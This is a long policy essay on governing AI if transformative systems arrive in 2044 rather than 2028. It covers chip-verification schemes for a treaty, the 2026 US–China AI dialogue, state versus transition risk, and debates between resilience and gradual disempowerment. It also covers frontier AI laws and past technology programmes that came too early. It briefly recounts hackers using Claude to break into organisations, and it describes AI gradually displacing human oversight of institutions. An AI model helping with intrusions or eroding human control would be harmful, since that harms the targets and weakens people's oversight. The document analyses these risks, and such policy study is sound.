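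The nuclear test ban shows that time alone is not enough to bring a treaty into force. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and India still has not signed the treaty. It can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Inspection was not the main obstacle, since the treaty's monitoring network has roughly 300 working stations and detected all six of North Korea's tests.

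An AI treaty that needed ratification by every country with a chip industry could get stuck in the same way. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Its members can also vote for faster cuts to chemicals already on the list without each country ratifying the change. An AI treaty would need a similar way to tighten its limits, since better algorithms would keep weakening any fixed limit on compute.

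### What inspectors could do with more time

Inspection methods take decades to mature. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA visit its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large secret weapons programme. In 1997, 40 years after its founding, the IAEA adopted a stronger protocol that gives inspectors wider access to places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. An AI agency could ask for such access from the start.

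In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord used a Cold War example to argue that people give up on verification too quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and separating the halves, so the other side could see from the air that the planes would never fly again. Under the START treaty of 1991, American crews cut up several hundred B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

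Ord argued that people think of such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time. He said that many who call AI verification impossible have spent less than a day on it. He suggested that the two countries could destroy equal amounts of computing capacity, which would also help with untracked chips. Destroying working equipment makes more sense to a government once it sees that its rival will lose just as much.

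Chips could also provide information about themselves. One method checks a chip's location by timing replies that the chip signs with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method doesn't show what the chip is doing.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip has been used for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a country misused 1 per cent of its declared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misused chip.

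Sampling cannot find chips a country has hidden, and as algorithms improve, a smaller hidden cluster will be enough to do damage. Each side would also have to trust the other's hardware. By the 2040s many Chinese data centers will probably run on Chinese chips, so American inspectors might have to take some of the chips apart to check that their reports are accurate.

Most chips in use today were not built for this kind of inspection, so replacing them is the slowest step. Suppose engineers and diplomats settle on a verifiable design by the end of 2030 and every AI chip sold after that follows it. If chips last six years, the last of the old ones would go out of use at the end of 2036. Inspectors would then have eight years to practice, until the end of 2044. An agreement in 2028 would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, satellite photographs, interviews and visits.

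### Why the time to catch a cheat shrinks

Gan's model examines what happens after a pause begins. A leading country and a follower both stop making AI more capable, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. At first 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from a leader that has stopped as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

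*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month.

The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, which shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so *a* doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts from the same place but catches up sooner.

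The other half of the model covers whether both governments would still want the agreement. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points from mutual restraint (before the cost of inspections), 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race. To deter cheating, inspectors therefore need only a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. When the catch-up time shrinks, they have to work faster to keep that chance, which costs more.

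| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of restraint after paying for inspections | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.0 |

After month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, inspections cost more than either country gains from restraint. Gan stresses that this date is only an example. Halving the cost of inspections moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the treaty also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, restraint becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

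Several of the model's assumptions deserve scepticism. No evidence supports the values Gan gives to survival and control, which determine the points. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in his simulation the leader still finishes first after restarting. It includes the cost of inspections but not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into a data center. Deterrence is also a low standard if cheating could lead to a catastrophe, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

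The assumption about compute matters most, because the catch-up time would not shrink if neither country could add chips during the pause. A treaty meant to last for years therefore needs to limit the total number of chips as well as their use. Inspectors who can already count chips could check both.

For someone planning for 2044, extra years help if they come before a pause but do harm if they come during it. Using the years beforehand to improve inspection could halve its cost, which in Gan's example would make the agreement last about 13 months longer. That would not be enough for Plan A's five-year pause. The model is of little use for a halt that began in 2027 with transformative AI still 18 years away, because it starts from AI that can already automate software engineering.

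### Whether parity helps

Export controls may preserve an American lead in 2028, but by 2044 the two countries could be roughly equal. In Gan's model, this would make an agreement harder to keep. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection.

If the two countries were also equal in capability, a country that cheated would be ahead from the first day. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, a country that starts cheating *d* months into the pause needs 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months to gain it. The table compares this with the time needed if compute grows more slowly, using the general version of the formula.

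| Time into the pause | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 3.9 months | 8.7 months |
| 5 years | 16 days | 5.3 months |

With Gan's other values unchanged, an agreement between equals would last about 12 months in the faster case and about 41 months in the slower one. Compute could hardly keep doubling every six months until 2044, because that would multiply it by about 69 billion. If the boom has slowed by the 2040s, a pause that starts then could last considerably longer than one that starts in 2028.

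The best argument that parity helps treaties is historical. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, partly because the plan would have left the Soviets permanently behind. It accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after roughly catching up. A country that is behind has little reason to freeze its position, and the leader has little reason to give up its advantage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks now.

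Gan's figures partly support this view. If the leader could expect 55 per cent, rather than half, of the control that comes from winning a race, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the agreement would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 45 per cent, it would last until month 25.7.

Parity probably makes a treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce, so good inspection would matter more in 2044 than in 2028. More countries could also have advanced AI by then, and a deal among five powers would be harder to reach than one between two.

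### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The two governments have started with something much smaller. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version announced the same plans but used the term AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

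Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and hire technical staff to do it. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, which the Hugging Face attack makes plausible.

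US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

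Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed on the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

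A wider agreement looks unlikely soon. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). McGuire thought the September results might be close to the most that relations allowed, and relations have since worsened. On 30 November the US government warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of smearing the country, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami this month.

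The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles nearly nine years later, in May 1972. If the AI channel took as long to lead to a treaty, the treaty would come in 2035, seven years after advanced AI if it arrived in 2028, but nine years before it if it arrived in 2044.

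## Governing two decades of powerful AI that falls short of transformation

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2044, governments will spend 18 years dealing with weaker systems that already affect jobs, crime, war and politics. Most plans barely cover those years because they focus on one decisive moment. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, while MIRI wants nobody to reach it. Neither plan would help a hospital protect its computers in 2031, or a finance ministry respond if fewer graduates find work.

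### What AI already does

AI can already find and fix weaknesses in software. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, seven teams built systems that searched large programs without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. Attackers can use the same skills. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

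In biology, AI has so far been better at answering written questions than at helping beginners with laboratory work. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and its partners tested models on difficult questions about virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. That summer Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because so few people in either group succeeded, and today's models are stronger than those it tested.

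The employment evidence is strongest for people starting their careers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, against 4.4 per cent overall, according to New York Fed figures in the Observer. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of both findings.

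AI can also change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the most persuasive versions tended to make less accurate claims. The researchers paid people to talk to the models, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

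### State risk and transition risk

The state and step hazards in Gan's model of a pause reflect a broader distinction, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates every year, while a step or transition risk comes with a single change, such as the arrival of transformative AI. People have good reason to reduce a state risk as early as possible, but the best time to face a transition risk may depend on what they can do to prepare.

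Living with AI that could help someone cause a pandemic or disable a power grid is a state risk. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The yearly rates in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Total by the end of 2028 | Total by the end of 2044 |
|---|---|---|
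| 0.5% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 16.5% |

Slow work to reduce a state risk can still be worthwhile over 18 years. Suppose a government could halve a 1 per cent yearly risk through a programme to improve its defences. If the programme took three years, the total risk by the end of 2044 would be 10 per cent instead of 16.5 per cent. If it took 12 years, the total would be 14 per cent. Neither programme would be ready by the end of 2028.

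State risk also counts against waiting. Suppose the arrival of transformative AI carries a 10 per cent risk in 2028, and that a successful arrival ends state risk. If state risk is 0.5 per cent a year, waiting until 2044 would be safer overall only if people used the extra 16 years to cut the arrival risk to below about 2.5 per cent. If it is 1 per cent a year, no amount of preparation would make waiting safer. This example favours early arrival, because it leaves out any lasting dangers that transformative AI might create.

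Ord uses the term "risk factors" for harms that matter mainly because they make other catastrophes more likely. In an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*, he said that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of this century's existential risk. He said mass unemployment caused by AI could be another risk factor, because distressed countries might turn to radical policies. Any estimate of the risk of a long wait should therefore include job losses, even if they never cause a catastrophe directly.

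### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the influential paper *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to become far more capable, but they think its economic effects will take decades because companies have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

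In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals can use AI without waiting for companies to reorganise. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary controls. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and that governments can help the defenders.

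Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to report flaws in the software that schools, hospitals and power grids use, where few people look for them now. They could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track who has access to dangerous materials. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely.

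They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the techniques are widely known and that the best freely available models are only months behind the leading ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license models, ban the release of weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. These controls would burden companies that had done no harm, and they could fail if one discovery made training much cheaper. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but eventually gave up, and encryption then made online banking and shopping possible.

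A late arrival strengthens this argument, since training will probably become much cheaper over 18 years. But a few months' delay with each new model could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, and think testing models before release could give defenders more time. A hospital that updates its software once a year would still gain little from the delay.

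The hardest part of resilience is getting governments to do it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not good at any of these. An executive order aimed at a few AI companies is much easier. With 18 years, even a slow government could strengthen hospital security and disease monitoring, but it would have to start before a disaster made the need obvious.

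Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are riskier for anyone who still expects transformative AI. In their original essay, they favour more competition and the open release of models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that is unsure whether transformative AI will arrive in the 2040s should leave open release until last.

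### The case that gradual change is the danger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot by AI systems. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because governments and companies need people to do the work. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of US economic output. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers, and those citizens can refuse orders.

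AI could weaken this dependence one job at a time. A company that let AI make purchasing decisions might outcompete one that had managers check them all, and a country that automated its army might worry less about mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Trying to fix one part of this problem can make another worse. If AI replaced many workers, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on the state for money at a time when it needed them less, so a future government could ignore them more easily.

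A society in which AI did nearly all the work would already have transformative AI. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could start much earlier, and after 18 years of it voters and workers might have less influence over what happened when transformative AI arrived. That loss of influence would be a serious disadvantage of a late arrival, even if no catastrophe happened first.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much of the economy AI controls and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Governments could also track where their tax revenue comes from. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 84 per cent of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and a steep fall in that share would suggest that it needed its workers less. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue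 and limiting AI's ownership of assets. They expect such limits to be mostly temporary, because companies would have strong incentives to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop humans from gradually losing influence to AI.

### How each side could answer the other

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow change gives people time to notice and object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse the process. He also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, which could cause upheaval before AI does it.

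An NBC exit poll from November 2026 provides some support for this view. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of the American voters polled said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Texas had already paused new data centers before most Americans had seen much effect on their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance works because politicians still need voters and companies still need workers. Strikes put less pressure on employers once AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a government with automated police could suppress protests more easily. Kulveit and colleagues could also challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will remain in charge of AI at work. A company may keep people in charge while AI is unreliable, but if human checks become its main expense, competition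 will push it to remove them.

For the next several years, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case. Employers still need people, voters are paying attention, and governments know how to fix weak hospital security. Kulveit and colleagues' argument becomes more important towards the 2040s, but some of its lessons are easy to apply early. A law that requires a human judge for every prison sentence, or a human officer to approve every use of force against a crowd, would change little while people still do those jobs, and would be much harder to pass once a government had replaced them.

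Both accounts are also compatible with many rules on current harms. A review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or displaced workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think society needs help to adopt AI well, so their sharpest practical disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues would probably be over measures that deliberately slow its use.

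### Which current laws would last

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protect employees who raise concerns, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also imposes transparency and safety duties.

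| Provision | Without changes until 2044 | Main thing to review |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Should still work | Whether it covers contractors and new kinds of developer |
| Incident reports | Useful, with growing gaps | The definition of an incident |
| Published safety plans | Useful only if someone checks them | The list of risks they must cover |
| Fines in fixed amounts | Too small to deter large companies | The amount, or a switch to a share of revenue |
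| Compute thresholds | A poor guide to danger | The number itself, every year |

Whistleblower protection should stay useful longest because it doesn't depend on how AI works. An engineer in 2044 will still be able to tell a regulator that a company has hidden a dangerous test result, as long as the company still employs engineers who see such results.

Incident reporting rules need more maintenance. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the Hugging Face attack exposed limits in the EU duty to report. It also cites an incident at RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, and recommends that regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose so that similar incidents do not go unreported. That would help for now, but legislators would still need to revise the definition of a reportable incident as AI agents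 caused new kinds of incidents.

The EU's fines are better designed for a long wait than California's because they can rise with a company's revenue. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

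Reviews also have to happen often enough. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four evaluations would be due by the end of 2044, but none by the end of 2028. A four-year cycle is frequent enough for the duties to test models and report incidents, which change slowly, but not for the compute thresholds.

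Even a well-drafted law can be replaced for political reasons. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The new version relies on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

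Congress could also override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban would have lasted until about 2035, nearly halfway to a 2044 arrival. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of the act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her version would suit a late arrival better, because states could update their rules while Congress was deadlocked.

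Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a federal proposal to override state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2028, a three-year override starting now would still be in force. If it arrived in 2044, states would have 15 years after the override expired to recover from a mistake, unless Congress kept renewing it.

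### If the predicted years pass quietly

People may stop listening to warnings about AI if the years named in them pass without a transformation. *AI 2027* has already been a small test of this. In February 2026, its authors judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in their scenario and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, the Observer reported. The Observer writer responded that the AGI date was "the wrong variable to organize around" and urged businesses to deal with the disruption already under way.

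Other reactions were less careful. Antena 3 reported the group's later dates under a Romanian headline saying that the end was coming later and AI would no longer destroy the world soon. In August 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a huge leap, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He treated the lack of a rapid takeoff so far as evidence against the warnings as a whole.

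There is less evidence that the rules themselves have lost support. California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025, a month after Sacks's comment, and New York's governor signed one that December. In November 2026, voters' interest in AI was high, and forecasters had moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier again. Colorado weakened its law under pressure from lawsuits, and nothing suggests that a missed forecast was the reason. A few months of disappointment followed by faster progress is also a poor test of whether support would last through ten quiet years.

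Warnings about transformative AI stay credible for longer if they give it a low chance of arriving each year. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who puts that chance at 50 per cent and one who puts it at 5 per cent. After three years without transformative AI, that person should find the second forecaster almost seven times as credible as the first. The second forecaster could still have been right even if transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2044, because a 5 per cent annual chance leaves a 40 per cent chance of 18 years without it.

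Forecasters can protect their credibility by publishing a range of dates and scoring their own predictions, as the AI Futures Project does. Governments can choose rules that do not depend on when transformative AI arrives. *Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to respond to many possible outcomes, because nobody knows what abilities transformative AI will have or which risks it will bring. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. If officials collect this evidence every year, they will have a record to show sceptical legislators in 2035.

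In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht recommends postponing most detailed proposals about superintelligence until human-level AI is in wide use. He thinks earlier proposals are likely to focus on the wrong problems, and that voters and politicians will take the subject seriously only once AI has disrupted their lives. Until then, he recommends work on job losses, fair access to AI and officials' understanding of the technology. This is good advice for most of an 18-year wait, but it depends on a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the gap lasted only a few months, governments would need to have at least drafted emergency measures before it began.

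Rules based only on present harms would leave gaps in oversight. A law passed only to stop deepfakes, for example, gives inspectors no reason to examine a model that a company uses privately for AI research. Legislators could write frontier AI laws both to reduce present harms and to watch for signs of transformative AI. Reductions in fraud, hacking and other harms could then justify the cost of the laws in years without such signs, while inspectors kept their access to the most capable systems.

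## Earlier policies that expected a technology too soon

Governments have several times predicted when a new technology would arrive, committed money or passed laws on that basis, and been wrong by decades. Of five well-documented programmes, four missed their targets. The fifth, which replaces encryption that quantum computers might break, started before any computer could break it and is still under way. A government that prepares for transformative AI to arrive in 2028 and has to wait until 2044 would be wrong by a similar margin.

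### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had been marked by better components, such as transistors in place of vacuum tubes, but the fifth was meant to reason from stored knowledge. MITI expected these machines to run the main computer applications of the 1990s. The ministry also wanted to answer criticism that Japan only exploited ideas from abroad.

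MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, and chose the technical approach at the start. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the core function of future computing and logic programming as the project's core language. In logic programming, a programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can identify the grandparents in the list. ICOT designed special machines to make many such inferences at once.

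*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. It finished on time with working prototypes, but hardly anyone outside research wanted them. Ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and tasks such as understanding speech could not be reduced to simple rules.

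In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put the project's economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he thought it would probably become enormous in the long run. More than 30 years later, logic programming is still a specialist field. Bibel was right to praise the gains from running many operations in parallel, but the systems that eventually benefited most from parallel chips learn from data instead of following logical rules.

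The most useful result of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was probably the engineers it trained. A June 1992 New York Times article, excerpted on Thayer Watkins's website, credited it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of them. That is far more than ICOT, the institute that ran the project, employed, so the figure presumably includes staff at partner companies.

Those people also had an interest in keeping the project going. Shapiro (1992), who worked on logic programming himself, attended the final evaluation workshop and compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One researcher after another praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT. MITI paid for two more years, mainly to make the software run on ordinary computers.

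### The American response

American officials took Japan's date seriously. In 1983 the Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. It aimed to produce machine intelligence within a decade and demonstrate it in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

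The initiative never produced the kind of machine intelligence it had promised, but some of its research continued. Carnegie Mellon University, which the initiative had funded, kept working on self-driving vehicles, and its team won the Pentagon's 2007 race through mock city streets. The initiative had expected such a vehicle in about ten years, but it took more than 20 and still needed a closed course.

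A group of American companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 to share the cost of long-term research. It closed in 2000 without becoming the rival to Japan that its founders wanted.

MCC also raised a legal problem, because companies that did research together risked antitrust lawsuits in which a court could award triple damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limited claims against registered ventures to actual damages. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, and it is still in force. It cost taxpayers very little and applies to any technology, so it was worthwhile even though the Japanese threat that prompted it never appeared.

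Britain and Sweden also responded to Japan. Britain's Alvey Programme ended in 1990, while the Swedish computer science institute founded in 1985 still exists. At least three other countries had based policy on Japan's mistaken forecast, though none of them was actually behind Japan in the technology.

### Breeder reactors

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, and ordinary reactors use little of it. A breeder reactor converts uranium-238 into plutonium, producing more fuel than it burns. In principle, this could yield 100 times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium.

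Planners expected to need that gain soon. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) traces the national programmes to the beliefs that nuclear power would double every decade and that cheap uranium would run out. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast up to 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the world had about 370 gigawatts in 2007. André Giraud, head of France's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1976 that 540 commercial breeders would be running by 2000 and 2,766 large ones by 2025.

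President Nixon wanted the United States to demonstrate a working breeder reactor by 1980, and the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee was meant to be that demonstration. President Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977, partly because a trade in plutonium would make it easier for other countries to build bombs. Congress kept funding it until October 1983. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to several billion, and the government and its partners had spent roughly $1.7 billion and done little more at the site than excavate it.

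France built its reactor, Superphénix. Parliament passed a law in 1972 to allow the consortium that would own it, and workers began preparing the site in 1976, a year before the government formally authorised the plant. The price of uranium had risen from $6 to $40 a pound in three years, so haste looked sensible. By the time Superphénix started up in 1985, the price had fallen to about $15.

Superphénix supplied electricity between January 1986 and December 1996 but was shut down for more than half of that time. It produced 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 7 per cent of what it could have generated at full power. Including dismantling, it cost about $14 billion in 2007 prices, or about $1.70 per kilowatt-hour. Based on figures from Cochran and colleagues, electricity from a new ordinary reactor would cost 6 or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

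The engineering company behind Superphénix laid off 430 of its 750 employees at the end of 1985. When a fuel tank leaked about 15 months later, the owners found that the specialist who managed the tank's database had gone, and it took them some time to access it. A programme can therefore lose its expertise even while its hardware is new.

In Japan, the target date for commercial breeders moved faster than the calendar.

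| Year of the plan | Date for commercial breeders | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1970 | 14 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 13 |
| 1987 | 2020–2030 | 33–43 |
| 2000 | 2030 or later | At least 30 |
| 2006 | 2050 or later | At least 44 |

Japan spent ¥1,480 billion on breeder reactor research from 1956 to 2007. Its prototype, Monju, had operated for about a year and a half when sodium coolant leaked from a pipe and caused a fire in December 1995. Operators restarted it briefly in 2010, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it.

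Breeder reactors failed mainly because the expected uranium shortage never came. Cochran and colleagues think breeders would probably cost at least 25 per cent more to build than ordinary reactors, which would add about 1.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds only 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in an ordinary reactor. Ignoring other fuel costs, breeders would have been cheaper only if uranium sold for more than $560 a kilogram. For most of the period from 1970 to 2009, it sold for less than $50.

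One of the report's contributors, Gennadi Pshakin, rejects its pessimism about the future of breeder reactors. Russia's BN-600 breeder has generated power fairly reliably since 1980, although it had 14 sodium fires by 1997. American test reactors also produced data that engineers still use in newer designs, including the Natrium reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*. In 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to build a small conventional reactor at Clinch River, so that site may still get a power plant.

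The breeder programmes also left behind about 250 tons of separated plutonium that could go into weapons. International inspectors assume 8 kilograms for one bomb, so this is enough for about 31,000 bombs. Nobody had found an economic use for breeders, but India used plutonium from its breeder programme in its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

After the second oil shock, Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. The law set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress made just under $20 billion available immediately and planned for $88 billion in total.

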